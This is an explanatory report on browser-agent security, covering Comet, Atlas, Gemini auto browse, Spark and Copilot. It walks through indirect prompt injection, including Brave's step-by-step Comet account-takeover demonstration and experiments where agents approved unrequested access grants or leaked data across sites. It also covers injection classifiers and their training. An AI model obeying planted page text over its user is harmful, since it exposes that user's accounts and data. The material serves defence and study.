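# The security of AI browsers and of agents built into mainstream browsers

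## How a browser agent works and how a web page can redirect it

A browser agent is a language model that reads web pages and operates a browser on a user's behalf. The user types a request, such as finding a cheaper flight on the same dates, and the agent opens pages, clicks, types and fills in forms until it has an answer or a finished booking. Some companies have built whole browsers around such a model, called AI browsers, including Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's former Atlas. Others have added an agent to an existing browser, as Google has done with Gemini in Chrome. Both kinds of agent often work where the user has already signed in to email, shops and work accounts.

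Anyone can publish a web page, and many sites let any visitor add text to their pages. An agent reads that text while it works, and an attacker can write it to make the agent abandon the user's task and carry out the attacker's. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's concession that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

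### The agent's loop

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes how the agent works in a loop. The user gives a task once, in ordinary language. Software around the model, usually called the harness, converts the current page into a form the model can read. The model, here called the planner, returns one or more actions, and the harness carries them out in the browser. The cycle then repeats with the changed page or a new one.

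When a user asks the agent to return a pair of shoes, the harness sends the planner this request and a view of the shop's home page. The planner replies with the next step, which is to click the link to past orders. The harness clicks it and adds the order list to what the planner has already read. This continues until the planner declares the task finished or needs the user. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the record of requests, pages and replies the interaction history. An address or card number in this history can remain available to the planner long after the agent has moved to another site.

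The planner can receive a page in four forms. HTML is the page's source code. Markdown is a light text format that keeps headings and links and drops most of the rest. The accessibility tree is the outline of labelled buttons, fields and headings that browsers produce for screen readers. The fourth is a screenshot. With a text form, the harness can attach an identifier to each element, and the planner returns the identifier of the element to click. With a screenshot, the planner returns screen coordinates. Some agents combine a text form with a screenshot.

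The view matters for security because it determines which text the planner receives. A comment in the HTML source reaches an agent that reads HTML but never appears in a screenshot, while words drawn inside a picture may reach only an agent that looks at screenshots. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, encountered this problem when they assembled a test set of attacked pages in all four views. (Several of them work at Perplexity, which sells an AI browser.) They kept a page only if the injection survived in every view and a clean copy of the page passed as harmless. About 14,500 of 48,092 pages drawn from live websites failed, even with up to three attempts at placing the injection. A test on an agent that reads screenshots is therefore weak evidence about one that reads HTML.

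Agents also differ in where they run. *GapLeak* (2026) distinguishes desktop programs that launch their own browser, extensions that work inside the user's existing session, and overlays embedded in the current page. An agent in the existing session can use every account the user is signed in to there, while one in a fresh browser starts with only what the user gives it.

### The boundaries that browsers keep between sites

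A browser may have a bank's page open in one tab and a stranger's page in the next, and browser makers have spent decades keeping the two apart. The rules for this, called the same-origin policy, separate pages by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address. Changing only "http" to "https" in an address gives it a different origin. According to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, the policy's purpose is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

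The policy restricts scripts, the programs that a page carries and the browser runs. Broadly, a script from one origin may send information to another origin but may not read information from it. The rule also applies within a single page, because a page can embed other pages in frames, often to show an advertisement or a payment form. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter of a Berkeley security textbook, explains that a frame has the origin of the address it came from, not that of the page around it. A script in an advertiser's frame therefore cannot read the page of the shop that displays the advertisement.

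Code that enforces such rules has bugs. The Chromium paper *Site Isolation* counts between 5 and 15 potentially exploitable ones in the page-rendering components of each of five successive Chrome versions. The feature it describes, also called Site Isolation, is a second line of defence. Chrome puts pages from different sites into separate processes, each in a sandbox that limits what the process can access, so a malicious page that breaks the rules within its own process finds little data from other sites there. A site is coarser than an origin, since it ignores subdomains and ports. Chrome switched the feature on for all sites on desktop computers in version 67, which raised memory use by roughly 10 to 13 per cent for people with many tabs open.

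Neither protection stops a person from copying a figure from one tab and pasting it into another, nor should it, because the person may see both. A browser agent does the same thing automatically. It reads a page on one origin, keeps the contents in its history and types on a page of another origin, and the browser handles each step as ordinary use. Parker (2025), writing for Google's Chrome security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says that a compromised agent free to use any site effectively bypasses Site Isolation, and that Chrome therefore limits the origins an agent may use during a task.

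Wang and colleagues measured how often an agent carries private data from one site to another. In their main test, the agent did a harmless task on a page with private details, such as a bank or pharmacy account, and then another on a page of a different origin, where an attacker had planted a request for those details. The researchers counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted into the second page. Atlas did so in 99 of 150 runs across all pairs of sites, including 29 of 30 when the second page was a Google Form and 12 of 30 when it was a GitHub page. The test used imitation pages. Because the researchers ran Atlas only three times on each pair, the totals are more reliable than the results for any single pair.

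Data can also cross between sites without an attacker, though the findings differ. When Wang and colleagues removed the planted text and let the agent visit the two pages one after the other, they saw no violations. But in *AgentTell* (2026), which also involved no injection, agents that carried private information leaked it in 61.1 per cent of sessions, despite an explicit instruction not to disclose it. The two studies used different measures. In *AgentTell*, an agent could reveal the secret without writing it down, through its choices on the second site, such as picking the route that matched the user's affiliation.

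Banning agents from carrying data between origins would prevent many leaks, but it would also make the agents much less useful. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants laptop specifications from several retailers collected in a note-taking app. Of the 56 harmless tasks they wrote for their own test websites, 22 require moving data between origins. A ban would also miss some leaks, since an agent can post private account details in a public comment on the same site that holds them.

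Origin is also only a rough guide to who wrote a piece of text. When an outside company's script adds content to a shop's page, the browser attributes it to the shop. Iqbal traced who wrote the elements on 1,270 real pages and found that the browser's usual record-keeping attributed 58.7 per cent of third-party elements to the page's owner.

### Indirect prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions placed in content the agent reads, meant to redirect it from the user's task. Zverev and colleagues list three ways an attacker can place one: running a whole website, posting on a trusted site as an ordinary user, or controlling a frame on a trusted page, such as an advertisement. None of these requires contact with the user or access to the model.

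The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Work before 2023 assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which strangers write part of the model's input through web pages or emails that an application fetches for it. One of the cases was already a browser feature, the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge, which could read the open page. Greshake and colleagues found that text invisible to the user could steer the chatbot. They expected the danger to grow as models gained the ability to act.

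Indirect prompt injection resembles several other attacks in name or result. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the application developer's, for example to make the model reveal them. Users also carry out jailbreaking, to get past the model's content restrictions. In indirect injection, the user is the victim and may have only asked for a summary. Phishing tricks a person into taking the harmful action themselves. Hossen describes a variety in which the attacker lures someone into pressing "approve" on a service's genuine consent screen; with an agent in the session, the attacker can target the agent instead. Phishing and indirect injection are hard to separate here, because language models also fall for ordinary scams that contain no hidden instruction.

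Ordinary browser attacks include exploits, which take advantage of programming errors; cross-site scripting, which inserts a script into a trusted page; and cross-site request forgery, which makes the victim's browser send a request that another site composed. Sandboxes, the same-origin policy and secret tokens in forms guard against these. Websites also sanitise what visitors post by stripping out anything the browser could run. This doesn't remove a plain English sentence, because the browser can't run it. The sentence does no harm until a model reads it, but then, as Iqbal observes, it can cause the same actions that sanitising prevents scripts from taking.

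Computer scientists have long called this structure a confused deputy. In the original case, which Hossen retells, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file and let callers name the output file, so a caller who named the billing file could have it overwritten. The compiler's authority came from one party and the target from another, and nothing checked that the authority was meant for that use. In a browser agent, the user's signed-in session supplies the authority, and the page can supply the target.

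The compiler's designers could have added the missing check, but the check is harder to state for a language model, because the model takes its entire input as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. The developer's rules, the user's task and the text of the page all arrive in that sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, a familiar attack on databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or an address. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data, and predicts the next token from everything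 that came before.

Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, draws the same lesson from the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle could act as a command. Phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel.

Developers try to separate the user's words from page text within the sequence by marking page text as untrusted and training models to give the user's words precedence. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but Parker, whose own company uses both, still describes the planner as inherently vulnerable. An experiment by Hossen shows that the protection can be uneven. Hossen placed a two-sentence note on a web page instructing agents to approve an access request that the user had never mentioned, or to register an outside address for the account's billing data.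 Without a defence, the agents did so in all 73 runs. Hossen then added an instruction that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. On one version of the consent pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved the request in 7 of 10 runs. On another version, which labelled the parties and used the usual vocabulary of access grants, it did so in 1 of 10. The samples are small and the websites were Hossen's own, but the same rule gave the same model very different protection depending on how the pages were worded. A boundary enforced by the browser would not depend on the wording.

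### A worked case: Comet in August 2025

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave disclosed an attack on Comet in *Agentic Browser Security*, having demonstrated it from start to finish. Brave makes a competing browser and was then developing its own agent. In the demonstration, a user opened a Reddit discussion, clicked the button that asks Comet to summarise the page, and did nothing further. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text from human readers until they click on it.

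| What the agent did | What the user had asked for | What the comment called for | Old boundary that did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the Reddit page, hidden comment included | A summary | That the agent follow its instructions | Sanitising, which removes scripts and leaves plain sentences |
| Opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address | Nothing further | The address | The same-origin policy, which would stop a script on Reddit from reading that page |
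| Started a new sign-in, so that Perplexity emailed a one-time code | Nothing further | A fresh code | The assumption that a person stands behind a sign-in request |
| Opened Gmail, where the user was signed in, and read the code | Nothing further | The code | The same-origin policy again, and the premise that only the mailbox's owner reads the mail |
| Posted the address and the code in a reply on Reddit | Nothing further | Delivery to a place the attacker could read | The human decision to press "reply" |

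With the address and the code, the attacker could take over the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib identified the fault in the first step, where Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. No component of the browser had failed in the usual sense, and Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail each answered requests from a signed-in user's browser. Chaikin and Sahib wrote that the same-origin policy and its companion rules are "effectively useless" in such a situation.

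The attack was a demonstration, with no reported victims and no count of how often it worked. It showed that the whole chain could run after one click in a product that people were using. According to Brave's timeline, Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and put in a first fix two days later, but Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published on 20 August. Further tests then showed that Perplexity had still not fully dealt with this kind of attack, so Chaikin and Sahib added a note saying so and reported the problem again.

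Brave also proposed remedies, including that browsers clearly separate the user's instructions from page content when they send both to the model. Willison (2025), commenting on the disclosure in *Agentic Browser Security*, answered that this was the unsolved part, because both end up in the same stream of tokens and nobody had yet shown a convincing way for a model to tell them apart. Brave's other proposals avoid that difficulty because they apply after the model has been misled: an independent check of each proposed action against the user's request, a mandatory pause before sensitive steps, and a separation between agentic and ordinary browsing.

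### What attackers want from an agent

The attacker in the Comet case wanted data. Other attackers use injections to change the agent's answer or make it act in the user's name. A tester has to look in a different place for each of these three goals.

An attack can change the agent's answer so that its summary or recommendation contains what the attacker wanted. Greshake and colleagues described search assistants that hide a source, misreport a document or insert an undisclosed advertisement. The evidence is in the agent's final text. An attack can also leak private information to someone who should not have it. The evidence is then wherever the information ended up, which in Brave's demonstration was a Reddit reply. Finally, an attack can make the agent buy something, send a message, change a setting or grant access without the user's request. The effects can outlast the session, for example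 when the agent approves an outside program's access to an account. Chen and colleagues therefore judge whether an attack succeeded by checking the agent's answer, the state of the test environment after the run, or both.

One attack may involve more than one of these. The agent in Comet took several unauthorised actions that led to the leak, and the browser might have stopped it at any of them. When an attack only changes the agent's answer, there is no unauthorised action to stop, because the agent is just reading the page and reporting on it, as the user asked.

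## What "on by default" means, and how far browsers have gone

The number of people a planted instruction can harm depends on how many have an agent in their browser and what it takes to start it. Press coverage tends to blur the second point. Sims writes in *Google Chrome has been silently pushing a 4GB AI model* that Google began turning Chrome into an AI browser in 2025. In Windows Latest's *Microsoft Edge feels more like Copilot than a browser now* (2026), a reviewer complains that Edge has become a home for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Both describe real changes, but a browser can contain a language model that does not operate web pages for the user.

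A feature is default-on when it is present or active without the user having chosen it. There are four degrees of this:

- The browser installs the feature, whether or not anyone uses it.
- The browser shows a button or panel for it.
- The feature can act once the user gives it a task.
- The feature reads pages or acts without being asked.

If a browser includes an agent's files but nothing runs them, a web page has no agent to redirect. A button that starts the agent exposes only the people who press it, though they may include many who weren't looking for an agent. An agent that acts on request is open to prompt injection during the task. If it acts without a request, an attacker doesn't have to wait for the user to do anything.

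By December 2026, Chrome and Edge both showed an assistant to people who had not asked for one. The agents that click and type in these browsers still started only when a user gave them a task, and most also required a paid subscription or a business licence. Google's Gemini Spark came closest to starting by itself, since it runs on schedules that users set up. Browsers have therefore shifted toward turning on page-reading assistants by default, while agents that act became available to more people in 2026 but remained opt-in.

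### Chrome's assistant and Chrome's agent

Google uses the name "Gemini in Chrome" for both an assistant that answers questions about the open page and the side panel where users start an agent called auto browse. Google made the assistant and the agent available on different terms.

Chrome's Gemini assistant came to desktop computers in the United States in September 2025. According to TechRepublic's *Google Touts ‘Biggest Upgrade to Chrome in Its History’ With Gemini AI*, users had to opt in when they first used it. The assistant did not work in Incognito windows. Users who ignored its button shared nothing with it, and the edges of the page glowed when Chrome was sharing the page's content.

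Organisations got a different default. Google (2025) told administrators of Workspace, its office software, that the assistant would be on unless they had already disabled the Gemini app. The rollout began on 2 October 2025 and covered plans for businesses, schools and non-profits, at first only for adults using English in the United States (Google, 2025). Google began extending it to more countries and languages on 10 March 2026 (Google, 2026). By then the assistant was available on all Workspace plans, and to people with personal accounts on Windows, Mac and ChromeOS. In May 2026, the regions that Google's *Gemini in Chrome* listed for administrators included Canada, India, Japan and Australia, but no country in Europe.

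Google's *The new era of browsing* introduced auto browse in January 2026 to US subscribers of AI Pro and AI Ultra, the company's two more expensive AI plans, for chores such as comparing hotel prices, filling in forms and collecting tax documents. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user opens the Gemini panel, describes the task and submits it. Gemini shows a plan, and the agent begins only when the user clicks "Start Task". As of August 2026, AI Pro subscribers could request up to 20 auto browse tasks a day and AI Ultra subscribers up to 200.

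Once started, the agent can use every site the user is signed in to. With permission, it can also have Google's password manager sign it in to others, without seeing the passwords. The user can do something else while the agent works. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, notes that Chrome's history marks the pages an agent opened in the background, so an employee can tell them apart from their own visits. Even when the agent works in the background, the user has started the task.

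The extra click distinguishes Chrome from Comet, where Brave found in August 2025 that a request for a summary was enough to set off the whole attack. A person who asks Chrome for a summary has not yet approved a plan for the agent to carry out. But the click does not protect someone who approves a sensible plan if the agent then encounters a planted instruction on a site it visits.

Google widened access to auto browse during 2026. On 22 April it announced the feature for eligible Workspace users in the United States (Still and Berschadski, 2026, *New ways to navigate the AI era*). In May the feature reached Chrome on Android (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). In October it came to desktop computers in India, as Cubbins (2026) reported on the 7th in *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India*. On 3 December Jacob Bank, a Google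 vice-president, announced that subscribers to AI Plus, a cheaper plan, could use it in the United States and India. Google sells that plan in more than 160 countries and territories, so subscribers in most of them still had no access.

Each of these steps let more people use the agent, but they still have to start it themselves. Paying for a plan does not necessarily mean that a subscriber wanted the agent, because Google's AI plans also raise the limits on its other Gemini tools, and people who subscribe for those get auto browse too. As the agent moves into cheaper plans, more of the people who have it will have subscribed for other reasons.

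### Agents that run on a schedule

Gemini Spark is Google's agent for longer errands, such as planning a trip or clearing out an inbox. *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) announced on 30 July 2026 that Spark could work through the user's browser, using signed-in accounts and saved passwords with the user's permission. Google began the rollout in the United States.

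Scheduling brings Spark close to the fourth degree. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* explains that users can schedule a task to run automatically in the background, at a set time or in response to an event. Its examples are a news update every morning at eight and a revised itinerary when a flight is delayed. The user makes the request once, and Spark may act on it days later, when the user is asleep or has forgotten it.

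Chrome asks for permission the first time Spark tries to connect to it on a given device, and Spark then asks for confirmation before every task that involves the web. Google does not specify whether a daily schedule counts as one task or a new one each day. If one confirmation covers the whole series, Spark can browse with nobody watching. Google allows for that possibility when it advises users not to schedule tasks they consider sensitive, because they may be unable to stop an unintended action if they are offline when the schedule runs.

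Spark can also move between the user's own Chrome, which requires the computer to stay awake, and a remote browser on another machine. If the user closes Chrome before the task is finished, Spark may continue in the remote browser. Google says that the remote browser pauses for the user at some stages, such as when a site requires a sign-in. The remote browser also keeps cookies from earlier sessions, including those that hold sign-in details. A site that still accepts such a cookie does not need another sign-in, so this pause is most likely to protect accounts that the user has not opened there before.

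If a schedule starts the agent when a message arrives, anyone who can send that message can choose when the agent starts. With an ordinary browser agent, an attacker has to plant text and hope that somebody's task leads the agent to it.

None of this is on by default in the strict sense. Users have to choose to use Spark, connect it to Chrome and write the schedule. As of August 2026, Google did not offer Spark in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. But Spark shows that a mainstream browser can already run agents unattended, and that changing a few settings would be enough to make such work more common.

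### The model that Chrome downloads

In November 2026 the security company TrendAI reported in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* that Chrome installs a 4.27 GB language model on qualifying desktop computers without asking the user. Any HTTPS website, which now means almost any website, can then run the model with no consent prompt, no sign that it is in use and no limit on how often.

TrendAI sells security products, but it is not the only source for the download. The computer scientist Alexander Hanff had described it in May 2026, and a reporter who checked the claim for Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* found the file on one Mac but not on another. After the reporter deleted it, Chrome put it back within minutes. Sims looked at two Windows computers that were a few years old, and neither qualified for the model. Hanff's middle estimate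 of the rollout's scale was 500 million devices, about 15 per cent of Chrome's users, but this is a guess.

SlashGear's *Chrome's 4GB AI Model Is Installed On Millions Of PCs* traces the model to 2024, when Google announced that desktop Chrome would include Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the user's machine. Most of the announcements were aimed at developers, and few ordinary users would have seen them.

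Gemini Nano helps with writing and detecting scams, but it is not an agent, because it does not go from page to page clicking and typing. The auto browse agent relies on models in Google's data centres, so deleting the local Gemini Nano file should not stop it working, and having the file does not give anyone the agent. A website that runs Gemini Nano uses the visitor's computer without telling them, which is a fair complaint. But running the model does not give the website access to the visitor's email or bank account, and an agent is worth attacking because it can have that access.

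Scam detection is harder to classify. It is useful only if it examines pages the user never submitted, so it presumably reads them without being asked. But it only produces a warning, so a planted instruction that fooled it could not send a message or buy anything. The instruction might still suppress the warning, which is bad enough on a fraudulent page.

Google did not answer Engadget's request for comment before publication. Mehrotra (2026), in *Google quietly rewrote Chrome’s AI documentation with important answers*, reported that Google rewrote its help page in August to explain the download. According to Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*, Google now tells users that the model is about 4 GB, that it requires 20 GB of free disk space, and that they can disable on-device AI in Chrome's settings. The new page addresses some of the complaints from the spring,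 but it came three months before TrendAI's report, so it is not a reply to the charge that websites can run the model unannounced.

### Edge and Copilot

Microsoft gives its assistant a more prominent place than Google does. In July 2025 it began testing Copilot Mode, which it presented as optional and which let users ask questions across all their open tabs. Windows Latest found that by March 2026 Edge's new tab page opened with a Copilot chat box by default. When the reviewer pasted a web address, it sometimes went into the chat box instead of opening the site, probably because of a bug. Engadget's *Microsoft is retiring Copilot Mode on Edge* reports that in May Microsoft abolished the separate mode and built its features into the browser on computers and phones. Users now had to turn off the features they did not want, instead of choosing whether to turn Copilot on.

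This is the clearest move toward default-on in either browser, and it concerns showing and reading. A user can ask Copilot to compare the televisions in six open tabs, or to pick up research from their browsing history. Maruccia notes in *Microsoft is baking even more Copilot functionality into the Edge browser* that Microsoft repeatedly describes this access as happening "with your permission", and that critics doubt how well the permissions work in practice. Even with permission, comparing six shops gives the model text from six websites at once. A sentence planted on one of them could affect what the user learns about the other five, without the assistant clicking anything.

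The agent that acts in Edge is a business product. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft announced that Copilot Cowork could take a request in the sidebar of Edge for Business and carry it out across several pages. According to *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the feature is generally available, but a company needs a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and pays by usage. Microsoft also planned to preview a recorder by the end of the year. It would turn a procedure an employee performs once into a skill that colleagues can reuse. A separate feature, already in preview, gives agents from Microsoft or other suppliers their own browser window, subject to the organisation's existing identity and permission rules. It requires Microsoft 365 E5, another business licence.

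### Agents that people install themselves

People who download an AI browser have chosen to use one, even if they have not thought about everything it can do. OpenAI offered its browser agent this way until the summer of 2026. It launched Atlas in October 2025 and announced in July 2026 that it would shut the browser down. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August as the shutdown date. Users had about a month to export their bookmarks, and OpenAI warned them not to stay on a browser that might stop receiving security updates.

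OpenAI discontinued the Atlas browser but kept its agent features, which it moved into the ChatGPT desktop app. It also offered an extension and a sidebar for Chrome. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes two browsers in the new app. One is built in and can sign in to accounts and download files. The other runs on OpenAI's servers, where agents finish tasks. The Next Web attributes the change to OpenAI cutting side projects and merging its tools into one program.

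The merger matters more for the spread of agents than the closure does. People who wanted Atlas had to install a separate browser, while people who install ChatGPT to ask it questions may now find a browser agent in the same program. Availability still depends on the plan, region and device, and employers can restrict it. Users still have to add the Chrome extension themselves, as well as Anthropic's extension for using Claude as a browser agent.

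Comet is likewise something that people install on purpose, but choosing a browser is a broader decision than choosing to let an agent act.

### Off switches and what administrators get

A user who wants less AI in Chrome has several settings to find. Turning off one feature can leave the others running.

| Feature | What people get without choosing it | What has to happen before it acts | Where to turn it off |
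|---|---|---|---|
| Auto browse in Chrome | A Gemini button, where Google offers the assistant | An eligible user submits a task and clicks "Start Task" | "Let Gemini browse for you", under AI innovations in Chrome's settings |
| Gemini Spark working through Chrome | No connection to Chrome | The user connects Chrome once, then confirms each web task | The Gemini in Chrome page of the same settings |
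| Gemini Nano | The model file, on qualifying desktops | It does not operate the browser | The on-device AI setting in Chrome |
| Copilot assistant in Edge | Copilot on the new tab page | It answers questions; reading tabs and history depends on permission | The Copilot options in Edge's settings |

These switches do not always turn everything off. Turning off "Let Gemini browse for you" stops the agent but leaves the assistant in place. Windows Latest found in March 2026 that Edge users could hide several Copilot features, but the browser still contacted Copilot in the background. Firefox has a single switch, called "Block AI enhancements", under AI Controls. This description comes from a post on the discussion site SoylentNews, not from Firefox's maker, Mozilla.

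At work, the default administrator setting often determines whether employees get an AI assistant in their browser. Google allows Gemini in Chrome in organisations that have set no policy on it, provided that the Gemini app is also on and the administrator has not blocked Chrome's generative AI features generally.

Auto browse, by contrast, appears to stay off until an administrator turns it on. Still and Berschadski wrote in April 2026 that it "can now be turned on via policy". Separate policies let the administrator list sites where the agent may or may not work. In May, however, Google's page for administrators still described auto browse as unavailable to managed users, so an administrator who read both statements would have struggled to tell whether they had an agent to switch off. The page may have been out of date, since Berschadski was describing employees' use of the agent by August.

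Companies can manage Comet with the tools they already have. Perplexity tells administrators to take their Chrome policies and replace Chrome's identifier with Comet's. This carries over rules such as which extensions employees may install. It is less clear that it would restrain Comet's agent, because Chrome's policies on auto browse were written for Google's product. An administrator would need to check Comet's own controls before assuming that a ban on agents in Chrome also applied to Comet.

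In January 2027, Microsoft is due to turn on web browsing inside the new Copilot desktop app. Links will open within the app unless an administrator sets a policy called BrowsingEnabled to "Disabled", which keeps them opening in the computer's default browser, according to *In-app browsing in the new Copilot desktop app will be enabled* (2026) on Topedia Blog, written by a blogger who follows Microsoft's business software. An organisation that does nothing will have one more place where its employees read the web beside a language model, though opening a link is much more limited than running an agent.

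## Prompt-injection classifiers: how they work and how well they detect

Users will rarely inspect the pages their browser's agent reads, so browser makers use software to check them. An injection classifier is a model that takes the content of a page and predicts whether it contains a prompt injection. It runs separately from the planner, so it may detect an injection that the planner would follow. Detection only helps if the browser responds in time to stop the attack.

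### What the classifier reads and what a flag does

According to Parker, Chrome's classifier checks every page the agent sees during a task, running in parallel with the planner as it chooses its next action from the same page. If the classifier flags content as intended to make the model act against the user's goal, Chrome blocks actions based on that content. Separate systems check for ordinary scams. Parker concedes that the classifier "cannot flag everything" that might influence the model, and gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

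A classifier that runs alongside the planner adds no delay if it finishes each step before the planner does, which favours small models. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), of Perplexity and Purdue University, trained a detector that typically took less than a second per page. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, took 23 to 36 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the system around the detector. The developer marks every tool whose output could contain text written by a stranger, such as the tools that fetch web pages, emails, calendar events and uploaded files. Whenever the agent uses one of these tools, the system sends the raw output to the classifier. It first removes anything another model has added, such as a summary, because an attacker could write a page so that its summary omits the injection. The system splits long pages into pieces,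 scores each piece separately, and flags the page if any piece is suspicious.

Flagging a page when any one of its pieces is flagged catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless pieces, and its errors on different pieces are independent, a harmless page of ten pieces has a 9.6 per cent chance of a false alarm. A developer who tests only on short extracts will underestimate how often the system wrongly blocks long pages.

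When the classifier flags a page, Perplexity's design replaces the content with a notice to the planner that the page was flagged. Without the notice, the planner might treat the missing content as a loading error and try again. The notice omits the details of the injection so that the planner cannot accidentally follow it while explaining the danger to the user. An attacker who sees the agent's reply also learns less about why the page was flagged.

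Anthropic says that classifiers in its Claude extension for Chrome scan all the untrusted content that reaches the model and adjust Claude's behaviour when they detect an attack. If the flagged text stays in the planner's input, the protection depends on whether the warning changes the planner's behaviour.

### How classifiers differ from spotlighting and training

Browser makers also try to make the planner itself harder to redirect by training it and by spotlighting, which marks page text as untrusted. Parker says Google has added known attacks to Gemini's training. Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain injections and rewards it for recognising them and refusing to follow them.

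With either measure, the planner reads the injection and has to resist it. A classifier adds a separate check that the browser can enforce whatever the planner decides. But the classifier is usually also a language model reading the same hostile text, so an attacker can try to fool both. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) observes that detection-based defences usually make attacks less likely to succeed without eliminating whole classes of attack.

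Some figures that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 separate the model's own resistance from the effect of the safeguards around it. The company ran an automated attacker that tried and combined known techniques, making 100 attempts in each test environment, and measured the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
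| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Without safeguards, Opus 4.5 resisted more attacks than the other two models. The original safeguards added very little protection, and the improved ones stopped most of the remaining attacks. Anthropic had improved both the classifiers and how the system responds when they flag something, so the figures do not show which change mattered more. The figures also come from tests with Anthropic's own attacker, and a different one might have had more success.

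### A test set built from live injections

In most earlier test sets, researchers wrote the injections themselves. BrowseSafe++, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, mainly uses injections found on live websites. It contains 38,675 pairs of pages, each consisting of an attacked page and an otherwise identical copy without the injection. The injections in 32,187 pairs came from live sites, and the other 6,488 pairs came from the earlier BrowseSafe test set.

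Chen and colleagues collected pages that a deployed browser agent had read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. They took all of the roughly 603,000 pages that the agent's classifier had flagged, and added as many as 3,000 pages a day that matched one of 25 suspicious text patterns. Removing duplicates left 1,092,957 pages. Three large models then checked each page twice for an instruction meant to redirect an agent from its task. Chen and colleagues kept the 58,036 pages for which at least four of the six checks were positive.

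These pages contained real people's data, so Chen and colleagues had a model replace names and write new prose while keeping the layout. They left each injection unchanged. Further checks, including the test that the injection survived in all four page views, reduced the final total to 32,187.

The test set includes an injection only if the deployed classifier or a text pattern flagged it and most of the votes then agreed. The test therefore can't measure how well a detector handles attacks that all of these checks missed, which are the ones a better detector would most need to catch.

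Most of the injections in the set are also openly worded. Chen and colleagues classed 37,095 of the attacked pages as explicit and 398 as stealthy, which means the injection reads like ordinary page text. In the earlier test, Zhang and colleagues found stealthy wording harder to detect. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of attacked pages a detector flags and the share of clean pages it lets through. Across more than 20 models, it averaged about 85 per cent for explicit wording and 75 per cent for stealthy wording. Placement had a similar effect. The average was 91 per cent for injections in hidden HTML comments and 74 per cent for injections that a model had worked into a visible paragraph.

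### How the trained detectors learn

Chen and colleagues used 29,500 of the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, which consists of two detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. Each starts from a model with 0.8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on every page with little compute.

The main difficulty is that harmless pages are full of instructions, such as "sign in to continue" or "add to basket", so a detector that treats every command as an attack would flag too many of them to be useful. A less obvious problem is that if the examples with attacks come mostly from forums and the clean ones from news sites, a detector can score well by learning to recognise forums. When Zhang and colleagues trained detectors without harmless text that resembled attacks, the detectors memorised words common in attacks.

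Training on pairs removes the trap, because both pages have the same topic, layout and ordinary instructions. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L(x⁺, x⁻) = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is its clean copy, and f(x) is the detector's score for a page x. A positive score leans towards "attack" and a negative score towards "clean".

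BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong classifications. The label is 1 for an attacked page and 0 for a clean one. The penalty is close to zero when the score strongly favors the correct label, and it grows as the score more strongly favors the wrong one. The factor of one half averages the penalties for the two pages. This term trains the detector to classify each page on its own, because in use it has no clean copy for comparison.

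The last term compares the two pages' scores. It is small when the attacked page scores higher than its copy by more than a margin m, and it grows when the gap is narrower or the copy scores higher. Softplus(z) is ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth curve that stays near zero for clearly negative values and rises almost in a straight line for positive ones. The weight λ sets how much this comparison counts. For the text detector, Chen and colleagues set m to 0.5 and λ to 0.75.

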